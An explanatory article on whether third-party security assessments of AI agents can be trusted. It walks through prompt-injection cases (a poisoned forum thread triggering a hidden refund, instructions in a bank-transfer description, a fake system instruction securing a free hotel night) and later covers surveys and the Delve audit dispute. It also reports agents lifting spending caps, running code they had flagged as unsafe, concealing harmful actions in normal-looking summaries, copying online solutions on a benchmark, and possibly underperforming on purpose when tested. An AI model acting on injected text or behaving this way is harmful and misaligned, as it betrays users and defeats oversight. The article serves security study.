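# Trust in third-party security assessments of AI agents

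## What a third-party security assessment of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email, code or a database. In a third-party security assessment, someone other than the developer examines the agent, usually to find out whether an attacker could turn it against its owner or users. The results matter most to relying parties, who had no part in the work, such as a company deciding whether to buy the agent, an insurer pricing the risk, a regulator or the public. They rarely have the access or skill to repeat the tests, so they have to decide how much to trust someone else's account of them.

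The practice is only a few years old and takes most of its methods from other fields, including penetration testing from computer security, auditing from accountancy and certification from product standards. These methods were all developed for things that stay fairly stable, such as a network, a set of books or a fire door.

### A customer-support agent and how it fails

An online shop might put an agent in charge of its support inbox. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent handles the case without any employee involved. It reads the email, looks up the order in the customer database, checks the shop's refund policy and, if the policy allows it, sends the money back.

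An AI agent that answers a shop's customer emails runs in a loop. The model itself only takes in and outputs text, so a surrounding program gives it the developer's instructions, the customer's email and a list of tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, calls this program the "harness". When the model outputs a request, such as to look up an order number, the harness runs the query, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a reply to the customer. The developer's instructions, the customer's email and the database record all end up in one stream of text, and the model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information.

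This makes prompt injection possible, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent follows them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 and written by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the attack to an old problem in computer security, the failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The injection is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page, file or record that the agent later fetches. Instructions and data are hard to separate in a support inbox, because a customer's email is both the request the agent must serve and text from a stranger.

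*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a simulated case close to the shop's. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received a harmless request to summarise a telecom forum thread that an attacker had poisoned. The agent marked a non-refundable gift-card order as refunded, then returned an ordinary summary of the troubleshooting tips, so the person who asked for it would have noticed nothing wrong.

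Live products have the same weakness. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how testers from the security firm Blue41 found it in the assistant of the Dutch bank Bunq. They sent two euro cents to a customer account, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the mechanism is clear.

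Injection lets an attacker influence an agent, and the damage depends on the data and tools the agent can use. The support agent could leak data by putting another customer's address into a reply, or misuse a working tool, for instance by refunding the wrong person. Both kinds of failure occurred when the security company DeepKeep attacked a demonstration travel-booking agent built by the actuarial consultancy Milliman. According to Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), the agent disclosed a supposed third party's booking details without any verification, inserted fake records on request, and confirmed a free night for a user who combined a fake system instruction with a story of personal hardship.

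Excessive permissions make each of these worse. The shop's agent only needs to read one customer's orders and refund at most what that customer paid, but a developer in a hurry may give it write access to the whole database. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, groups this under "excessive agency", meaning too much functionality, permission or autonomy. The item rose from sixth to third in OWASP's August 2026 ranking of risks for language model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Written limits help only if the agent cannot change them. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models they tested bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

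### Why the model, the tools and the permissions belong in one test

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injected email achieves little against a tightly confined agent with few permissions, but the same email could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes to systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. The Forum's brief cites a rule of thumb known as the "lethal trifecta": the danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The support agent needs all three to do its job, so the shop cannot remove any of them. It can narrow them, for instance by letting the agent see only the sender's own orders and send refunds only to the card that paid.

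An agent's design can change the risk without making the model harder to fool. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an email agent split into a reader and an actor. The reader processes the raw email and writes a structured summary, but has no privileged tools. The actor can send email but receives only the summary, so a stranger's words have no direct path to the tool. False information in the summary could presumably still mislead the actor.

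The shop therefore learns fairly little from a score for the model alone. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) reports a benchmark of five models in customer-service conversations, with retrieval, browsing and tools all switched off. Such a test can show that a model promised a refund it should have refused, but not whether any money would have left the account or whether a limit in the payment system would have stopped it. Testing every part separately can also miss problems. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argued that a scheme which certifies components one by one will pass a system whose agents each comply but cause harm when they interact.

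OWASP advises assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled. Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language models, called in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) for enforceable controls on what these systems can "access, decide and do". OWASP drew on thousands of real-world incidents for the ranking, but relatively few involved prompt injection, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent the attack, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks went unnoticed or if practitioners overrated the threat. The case for limiting permissions holds either way, since a refund cap in the payment system also blocks oversized refunds that an agent issues by mistake.

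### The kinds of outside assessment

At least six kinds of work are called assessments, and they differ in what the assessor can see and who usually pays.

| Kind | What the assessor examines | Access | Usual payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Whether an intruder can break into the software, accounts and network around the agent | From a public address only, up to source code and test accounts | The developer, often because a customer asks |
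| Red teaming | What the agent does when someone attacks it as an adversary would | From the public product up to special versions with safeguards off | The developer, a government body, or the sponsors of a competition |
| Controls audit | Whether the company follows stated practices, such as removing a former employee's access | Internal documents, staff, samples of records | The company under audit |
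| Certification | Whether a product or organisation meets a published standard | Whatever evidence the standard demands, sometimes including tests | The applicant |
| Public rating | How products compare on one yardstick | Often only public material or the public product | The rater, its funders or its subscribers |
| Incident investigation | What happened in a failure, and why | Logs, agent transcripts, staff | The developer, an insurer or the state |

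SOC 2, the best-known controls audit among American software companies, is an accounting-profession framework under which an auditor reports on a service company's security controls. An auditor may review how the shop's developer approves changes to the refund agent but never send the agent a hostile email. A red team may send such emails without reviewing the approval process.

Penetration testing and red teaming developed separately, but they overlap. In February 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey in under two hours and reached 46.5 million chat messages. Milliman attributes the breach to an SQL injection vulnerability behind 22 entry points that required no login. SQL injection is a decades-old technique of typing database commands into a field meant for text. Testers who only chatted with the model might well have missed this vulnerability.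 When OpenAI invited CAISI to attack ChatGPT Agent, the government team combined specialists in ordinary cybersecurity and in AI agents.

Assessors' access limits what they can find. DeepKeep, the company that attacked Milliman's travel agent, used only the public endpoint and saw no code, as a real attacker might. An assessor with that access can prove that a weakness exists but can't show that there are no others. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave some assessors models with fewer safeguards and gave others the model's written reasoning, partly so that they could spot a model underperforming on purpose because it had detected a test. It has also asked outsiders to review its methods when the experiments were too large for them to repeat. Those reviewers check the developer's reasoning and evidence but have no results of their own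 to compare with OpenAI's.

Assessors can also have a financial interest in the result. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favourable result, but an assessor may still hope to be hired again. DeepKeep has the opposite incentive, because it sells a firewall for AI systems and benefits from finding many weaknesses. Milliman went on to try that firewall on the same agent and reported that it blocked 94 per cent of attacks. Milliman does not state who paid for the exercise. The weaknesses may all be real, but a buyer would still want to know about the conflict of interest.

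### From developer to relying party

In a third-party security assessment, the agent's developer picks an assessor, settles the scope (the exact agent, model version, tools, data and period covered) and gives the assessor access to some part of the system. The assessor carries out the assessment and writes a report. The developer often reads the draft and may have the right to remove things from it. The person relying on the assessment receives the finished report, a summary, or only a badge on a website. The developer controls much of this process. OpenAI, for example, lists scope, the choice of testers, the models they may use and the format of their reports as the things to settle in its own external red-teaming campaigns.

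A relying party at the far end of this chain has four questions to ask:

- Was the work done?
- Was it competent?
- Was the assessor free to report bad news?
- Does the result still apply to the agent in use?

It is hard to tell from a document whether the assessors did the work, because a description of a test they never ran can read the same as a report of one they did. Raw evidence helps, such as the detailed traces and steps for reproducing every finding in Milliman's full red-team report. The public paper has only a line or two on each finding.

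An assessor can carry out the tests and still get a wrong result. CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the solver must find a hidden string, and identified three instances in which GPT-5 had found a solution on the internet. In one of them, the model fetched a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the string from it. A score that counted those challenges as solved would overstate the model's hacking skill, and only someone who read the transcripts would know. Similarly, the support agent could look safer than it is if a tester recorded "no refund issued" when the refund tool in the test version was broken.

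An assessor's contract is better evidence of its freedom to report bad news than its reputation is. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and class the assessor's own work product as confidential. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and names several outside reports that were published after it. Those reports show that publication was possible, but not whether anything went unpublished.

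Whether a result still applies may be the hardest of the four questions to answer for an agent, though it would be routine for a fire door.

### Why agents strain the older methods

An agent can respond differently to the same email on two occasions because models produce their output partly by chance. A single clean run therefore proves little. CAISI's staff tried five malicious tasks against an agent running on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt. After 25 attempts at each attack, it was 80 per cent. If every attempt had independently had a 57 per cent chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. So some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked far more often than the average, and a buyer who saw only the average would not know this. The tasks also varied in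 severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

An agent that resists most attacks can still be breached by an attacker who keeps trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, a 0.5 per cent rate would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after about 140 tries, and an attacker could send that many emails to a support inbox. The contestants had advantages that a stranger writing to the shop would lack,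 such as seeing the conversation so far and knowing the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to one-step attacks, not as the frequency of attacks in the world.

Attackers also study the defence in front of them. The strongest existing attack succeeded against the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the success rate rose to 81 per cent on tasks they had held back from the development work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests of 12 published defences. The attacks broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Those original tests used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic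 methods that took no account of the defence. A report built on such tests can be honest and still badly mislead the shop.

An agent can change after it is assessed. The model's supplier may release a new version, the developer may add a tool for issuing store credit, or a manager may raise the refund limit from 50 euros to 500. Any of these changes can invalidate a good result, even though the badge on the website stays the same. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A shop that switches to a cheaper, less robust model may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that people developed against the more robust one.

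Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, has responded by repeating it with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Rounds this frequent can roughly keep up with new models, but they do not cover the shop's own instructions, tools and refund limit, which somebody would have to retest after each change.

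## Why developers of AI agents doubt outside security testing

Developers may have sound reasons to hesitate before letting outsiders retest an agent after every change. The testers may not know how to attack an agent. They may sell the product that fixes the problems they find, or see data and source code that the developer would rather keep private. They may test a set-up that no customer uses, or report weaknesses that no patch can remove. Nobody knows how many developers of AI agents hold these doubts, because no published survey appears to have asked them about outside testers. The closest surveys asked security managers who buy tests, and companies that sell security testing ran most of these surveys.

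### The doubts and how far they hold

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, surveyed 150 senior security leaders for a report released in January 2026. According to Cobalt's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, only 36 per cent were fully satisfied with their current testing firm, 23 per cent named testers' lack of expertise as a top problem, and 37 per cent said a need for AI-specific expertise would motivate them to switch. Cobalt hopes to win those customers, and people who are "not fully satisfied" may have minor or serious complaints. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues more broadly that the results of red teaming depend heavily on who does it, and that companies have so much freedom in choosing what to test that it can become "security theater", which reassures people without making anything safer.

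Some outside testers are skilled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute that found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. But a small developer can't hire those government teams and has to judge whoever offers to do the work. It can check a reported weakness by repeating the attack. A report of no weaknesses is harder to check, because a weak tester may not have thought of the right attacks, so the developer needs a record of what the tester tried. Buyers seem to want both kinds of evidence. The security firm Intruder asked 500 security and engineering leaders in the US and UK what would most damage their trust in penetration tests run by AI. According to The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026), 25 per cent chose poor visibility into what the test covered and 21 per cent chose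 a lack of reproducible proof.

Conflicts of interest like DeepKeep's are hard to avoid, because most testers have something to sell. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) classes 32 per cent of findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12 per cent in other systems, and Cobalt's chief technology officer recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells. A developer can still see for itself whether an attack works, for example by watching a hostile email get the support agent to refund the wrong person. The tester's commercial interest is more likely to distort the severity rating and the recommended purchase, and a developer would do well to get a second opinion on both from someone with no product to sell. The developer isn't neutral either, since a low severity rating saves it work.

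Buyers seem to worry more about data privacy than about the quality of the tests, at least when the tester is an AI tool. In Intruder's survey, 40 per cent named privacy among the biggest barriers to adoption, 36 per cent named safety on live systems, and only a quarter named test quality. The security tests that reached real companies in July 2026 suggest that the fear about live systems is reasonable. Testing firms are cautious too. CREST, an industry body for security testers, surveyed 26 providers of penetration tests, mainly about work for financial companies. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 92 per cent thought a tester needs the client's explicit approval before sending client information to outside AI services. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own.

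Some developers worry that outside testing will expose their secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that secure facilities and procedures can give outsiders deeper access with limited risk to security, but it acknowledges that the facilities now in use fall short of what is possible. A shop that uses an agent has a cheaper option. It can give the tester a copy of the agent with invented customers in the database and a payment system that moves no money.

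Testing a copy of a shop's agent protects the real customers, but the developer can object that nobody uses the copy. The test will overstate the danger if the tester gives the copy wider permissions than the real agent has, and understate it if the tester disconnects the refund tool. The real agent also keeps changing. In Intruder's survey, 68 per cent of organisations released code at least daily, while 47 per cent went more than a month between full penetration tests of even their most frequently tested application. Cobalt's *Majority of security leaders say traditional pentesting can't keep pace* reports research by the analyst firm Omdia in which 53 per cent of respondents said that manual tests and similar methods give a static view that is obsolete by the time the report arrives. That seems too sweeping, because a March report that the payment system has no refund limit is still right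 about the limit if nobody has changed the system since. The developer can also write the scope into the contract, so that everyone knows which agent the report describes.

The hardest doubt to answer is probably that testing finds weaknesses no patch can remove. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay for security professionals, argues that blocking one successful prompt does little for users, because another will turn up, often on the same day. *Agent Security RFI*, a policy paper on agents, adds that even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a weakness has gone or that the fix holds in other contexts. Results from Cobalt's own tests are consistent with this. Organisations had fixed only 38 per cent of the weaknesses it found in language model applications, the lowest share for any type of system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's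 *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds*. Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes this largely to flaws in the models themselves, which customers often can't repair. The previous year's report, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, put the share at 21 per cent, so there may have been some progress if the two counts are comparable.

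A developer who receives ten findings of this kind may reasonably doubt that they were worth the money. The essay recommends that private reports to developers address the agent's architecture instead of single prompts, which gives the developer something to act on. The shop can't rewrite the model, but it can narrow the agent's permissions or choose a different model. The essay may be right that prompt injection "can't be fixed", but some models resist it much better than others. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest.

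### What the Cobalt surveys measured

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the share of organisations that rely entirely on automation for security testing fell from 29 per cent to 9 per cent between Cobalt's 2025 and 2026 surveys, each of around 450 cybersecurity professionals. Cobalt writes of full automation "as a preferred approach". In June 2026 trade publications reported the fall as a collapse of trust in automated security testing. Both the Infosecurity Magazine headline and *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) present the result as a measure of trust. Neither reliance nor preference measures trust, because a company can trust an automated scanner and still pay a person to look for what it misses.

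The surveys suggest a move towards mixed methods. In 2026, 47 per cent of respondents preferred a combination of people and automation, up 22 percentage points in a year. Automated tools had missed critical flaws at 78 per cent of the organisations, but this figure includes no comparison with human testers, who also miss flaws. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the respondents worked at organisations with more than 500 employees, so the survey excludes one-person developers.

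Cobalt has a mixed commercial interest. It sells human-led testing and benefits when customers turn away from full automation, but four weeks after the June reports, Cobalt (2026) announced its own "autonomous" penetration test, with human experts directing each job. Intruder has a commercial interest in automation, and its survey was more favourable to AI testing, finding that 55 per cent of organisations already used AI penetration testing across their systems and fewer than 1 per cent had no plans to try it. Both results can be true, because an organisation can use AI testing without relying on it alone.

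These surveys compare people with machines rather than outsiders with a developer's own staff. A company can run a scanner itself or hire an outside firm that runs one. HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, asked security professionals a more relevant question. According to Digitalisation World's *Nearly half of security professionals agree GenAI is their biggest security risk*, 68 per cent of respondents considered external and unbiased review the most effective way to find safety and security problems in AI. However, HackerOne sells such reviews, and security professionals may see outsiders differently from the people whose work the outsiders criticise.

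The lack of published third-party test data is also weak evidence that agent developers distrust outside testers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 leading agents, 23 of which have no third-party testing data. But the developers of 25 of the 30 don't disclose internal safety results either.

### Developers who have not heard of the risk

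Developers' ignorance and lack of money are much better documented than their distrust of outside testing. For *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent Chinese developers of AI agents. They received 80 responses to a screening questionnaire and invited the 28 people who had built at least one agent on their own, outside a company. All 28 took part. The researchers recruited 20 of them through the social platform Rednote, 6 through WeChat and 2 through personal contacts. Only one had a background in security or privacy. Each received 360 yuan, about 50 dollars, for an online interview that lasted 40 minutes on average. The researchers asked what the developers understood about the risks, what they did about them and what stood in their way, and sorted the answers into themes.

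Only one of the 28 developers interviewed brought up prompt injection unasked. Eleven were unaware of attacks such as evading or reverse-engineering a model, even when the interviewer named them. The developers worried mostly about what users would see, such as false answers or unsafe content for children. Thirteen admitted sending user data to outside services or storing it without encryption. Zhang and colleagues concede that volunteers for such interviews are probably more engaged than average, so awareness among independent developers in general may be even lower.

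Eight developers were indifferent to privacy, often because they believed their users were too. Nine put off security until their product had grown or faced a concrete threat, and the developers generally saw little need for it while they had few users. Nine also cited a lack of time, money or computing power. Thirteen had built their safeguards by hand, largely because they didn't know specialised tools existed.

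Thirteen participants described the platforms they build on as opaque, and some complained that the agreements they had to accept at registration shifted liability onto them. Eleven said their products received little or no legal or regulatory auditing, largely because they shared them through chat groups and social media rather than mainstream app stores.

None of this amounts to distrust of testers. The interview topics Zhang and colleagues describe do not include outside testing, and the most closely related remarks are favorable. One developer suggested that universities could act as supervisors. Another thought that independent developers needed stronger regulation and wanted vulnerability testing built into the tools.

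A developer who distrusts testers might change its mind after seeing a good contract and a sample of their work. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to look for a tester, and a developer without money can't hire even a trustworthy one. Counts from 28 volunteers in one country can't establish what share of all developers is in each position, but they make it unlikely that distrust is the main reason small agents go untested.

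### Eurostar and ToolJack

In June 2025 the British security firm Pen Test Partners reported several flaws in the customer chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Eurostar had not commissioned the work, but it had a published policy for such reports. According to City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar's server properly checked only the newest message in a conversation, so a user could alter the earlier ones, get past the content controls and extract the chatbot's internal instructions. The testers could also make code run in their own chat window, and the server did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers.

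Eurostar replied that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Critics in the security field went further and objected to calling most of the findings vulnerabilities. In their view, the word implies that an attacker has crossed a boundary, for instance by reading another passenger's booking, and Pen Test Partners had not shown that. A help chatbot without tools can do little harm when someone gets it to give an odd answer, and some AI companies publish their chatbots' internal instructions anyway.

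The critics are right about the severity of what the testers demonstrated, but Pen Test Partners is also right that the flaws were real and would matter far more if Eurostar gave the chatbot access to bookings or personal data. In the shop's refund agent, a customer who could rewrite the earlier conversation might invent a promise of a refund. Pen Test Partners responsibly did not try to reach other users' conversations, so it could not show whether the worst case was possible. Testers who keep within such limits will sometimes present a weaker case than the facts would support, and a developer should not conclude from the missing proof that the agent is safe.

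Eurostar's handling of the report is harder to defend. It did not answer emails sent on 11 and 18 June. Pen Test Partners then contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. By the firm's account in SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), a Eurostar security executive suggested that continued attempts to draw attention to the issue could look like blackmail. Eurostar later acknowledged that it had overlooked the first email. City AM reports that Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws, but a senior tester at Pen Test Partners said the firm still did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every one.

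The dispute over ToolJack was more polite. Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Desktop, an application that lets Anthropic's model Claude work in the user's browser. The attacker must already control a process running under the victim's account on the victim's machine. The attacker can then take over the channel between Claude and the browser and send Claude fake web pages. In one test, the user had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both made up by the researcher.

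Anthropic's security team acknowledged the quality of the work but classified the report as "Informative" and placed the attack outside its threat model, the set of attackers a product is meant to withstand. Someone with that much control of a machine can already read files and record keystrokes, and Claude Desktop is not designed to defend against other programs run by the same user. Preamble calls this position reasonable and consistent with industry norms.

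Preamble still has a point about the kind of harm. Claude refused every attempt to make it run the attacker's commands, across 14 versions of the planted text, but it did repeat the invented content in its summaries, which is enough for an attacker who wants a manager to read false sales figures. Anthropic's argument is also a little weaker because, by Preamble's account, the stolen credentials identify the user and not the device. An attacker who has broken into one computer could therefore reach the browser on the victim's other computers as well, which ordinary control of the first computer wouldn't necessarily allow. However, the first break-in is still difficult, and the researcher tested only one product on three devices.

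Anthropic decided what its own defences cover and judged that the report fell outside them. Every developer has to set such a limit. Buyers need to know what it is, because their own staff will have to protect whatever falls outside it.

### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports results that challenge some developers' doubt that outsiders would find anything useful. The team, at IBM Research, tested two unnamed proprietary agent products in 2025. Such products usually face stricter coding standards and security reviews than open-source agents, so one might have expected fewer flaws, or at least subtler ones.

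The first product was a programming assistant. When the owner of a software project tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, searches the code and proposes a fix. The testers received the source code and an infrastructure diagram, and they attacked a copy that the developers had isolated from live services. They thought this information saved time but that a determined attacker could manage without it. An attacker who could only file bug reports could influence the proposed fix by hiding instructions for the assistant in a report that looked harmless to the owner. More seriously, the attacker could use the same method to run commands on the machine that hosted the assistant, and from there reach stored copies of other projects' code.

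The second product was a platform where customers build their own agents. The testers could run system commands on the platform's servers, partly because the platform let customers write their own tools. When the testers asked an agent for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model flagged the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The environment did not limit outbound connections. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

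Afterwards the testers asked the development teams what they had relied on for security. The bug assistant's team answered that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That consent meant little when the user could not see the hidden instructions. The team had also restricted which commands the assistant could run, but some of the permitted commands could start others. Finally, the team assumed that cloud infrastructure that was safe for ordinary software would also be safe for an agent. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the assistant's actions came from inside the trusted network.

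The testers clearly had the necessary skill, and they did the first job without touching the live service. Even if the isolated copy differed from the real product, as a sceptical developer could object, some of the flaws, such as the weak command filter, were in the assistant's own code and would presumably have gone live with it. Most of the flaws could also be fixed. Eykholt and colleagues recommend confining the machine that the agent runs on, restricting its outbound connections and reducing its permissions. However, two tests that the testers chose to publish can't show how common such flaws are, and readers have only the testers' account of them.

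Eykholt and colleagues argue that the ways to attack an agent have grown beyond typical developers' expertise, so they don't expect developers to solve the problem by trying harder. They call for ready-made protections, such as a hardened environment that a developer can add with a simple call to an outside service. Some of the independent developers in China asked for similar protections.

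## Delve and the disputed SOC 2 reports

A developer that wants to sell an AI agent to a large company will usually have to show a SOC 2 report, whether or not anyone has tested the agent by attacking it. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of producing hundreds of them from a template. Delve denies faking anything. Delve had advertised several AI companies as customers, so the dispute matters for what buyers of agents can learn from SOC 2 reports, the documents they are most likely to receive.

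### How auditors produce a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The criteria are general. For example, they require a company to remove people's access when they no longer need it, but the company chooses how to do that and writes down its own procedure, which auditors call a control.

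Suppose the developer of the online shop's refund agent wants a SOC 2 report. Its managers describe the system, including the product, staff, cloud services and controls, and sign an assertion that the description is accurate. The developer then pays an accounting firm to examine it. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed firm of certified public accountants may do this examination. The firm issues an opinion rather than a certification, so the common marketing phrase "SOC 2 certified" is imprecise.

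In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. To test whether the developer removes access when people leave, the auditor might take a list of 30 people who left, pick five, and compare each leaving date with the date the developer closed the account. If one account stayed open for a month, the auditor records an exception. Otherwise the auditor writes "no exceptions noted" beside the control. The auditor can't test a control that wasn't used during the period, such as incident response at a company that had no security incidents, and should state this in the results.

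The company's managers write the assertion and the description, and they usually choose the controls. The tests, the results and the opinion must be the auditor's own. The profession's independence rule bars auditors from taking over management's job or examining their own work, or appearing to do either. A software platform can help a company collect evidence and draft its description without breaking this rule. But if the platform also writes the test results, the people who helped the company prepare are also evaluating that preparation.

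### What a SOC 2 report leaves out of an AI agent

The criteria don't require anyone to attack the refund agent, or even to commission a penetration test. Processing integrity, the category that comes closest to covering such attacks, concerns whether a system's processing is accurate and authorised. A developer could include it and list the refund cap as a control, and the auditor could then check that the payment system enforces the cap. But the category is optional, and a developer who has never thought about prompt injection is unlikely to write a control for it.

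The tests may not cover the company that supplies the model, because SOC 2 lets a developer leave a supplier's controls out of its report and refer readers to the supplier's own report. That report will probably describe how the supplier protects its servers, not how often its model follows a stranger's instructions. A Type II report also covers a period that has already ended. AIUC-1, an insurance-linked certificate for AI agents, is meant to fill some of these gaps.

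A sound controls audit is still worth having, because a competent auditor might well have asked about the ordinary infrastructure weaknesses that the IBM testers found, such as the unrestricted outbound connections.

### Fast compliance and the leaked drafts

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted the company, which raised $32 million in July 2025 and reached a valuation of about $300 million. Delve promised to use AI to get customers through SOC 2 and similar frameworks in days instead of months.

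The fullest description of the service comes from Delve's accuser, who worked for one of its customers and writes under the pseudonym DeepDelver (*Delve*, 2026). By this account, Delve's sales staff said that a customer would need about 10 hours of work instead of hundreds. They first quoted $15,000, then came down to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price included a certificate for the international standard ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. The platform then supplied finished security policies, ten default risks for the risk assessment and minutes for a board meeting that never took place. The customer could publish a web page showing its security measures as complete before it had done any of the work.

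DeepDelver puts the total effort at about four hours plus two hours per employee. Doing the job properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. The author admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software repeated them in answers to a buyer's security questionnaire. People rarely invent such admissions, but the author also has a motive to blame Delve.

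In late December 2025, someone emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. A few days later, Kaushik replied to customers in an email that DeepDelver reproduces. He blamed "human error" for the exposure, confirmed that the spreadsheet contained links to draft audit reports, and assured customers that their reports were valid.

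### The accusation, the denial and Y Combinator's decision

DeepDelver published the accusation on 18 March 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*. DeepDelver alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms signed whatever they received. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99 per cent of Delve's recent customers had gone through two firms that operate from India behind American addresses, though the location of an auditor's staff matters much less than whether they tested anything.

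The security blogger jcmunera dates Delve's first rebuttal to 20 March. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports, not Delve, and that customers may bring their own auditors. It argues that similar wording is normal because most companies adopt a standard set of controls, and that the ready-made board minutes were only templates for customers to edit. Soon afterwards, Delve published a notice promising customers free new audits by firms that had passed the profession's peer review, free penetration tests, and formal letters from auditors to show to their own buyers.

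By early April the founders' tone had changed. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some audit firms from its network and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He also accused DeepDelver of being an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and run a smear campaign.

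The December email described an accident, with no clear mention of a cyberattack. Both accounts could be true if an employee left the spreadsheet open and a hostile customer copied it. But neither is a reason to think the leaked files are forgeries. Kaushik himself calls the spreadsheet "our audit tracking spreadsheet", and complains that claims about the data were fabricated and that data was taken out of context.

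Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, confirmed it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The Tech reports that Kocalar described the same event as "parting ways". Tan did not confirm any particular allegation, so the decision shows that an early backer lost confidence in Delve but provides little evidence about the reports themselves.

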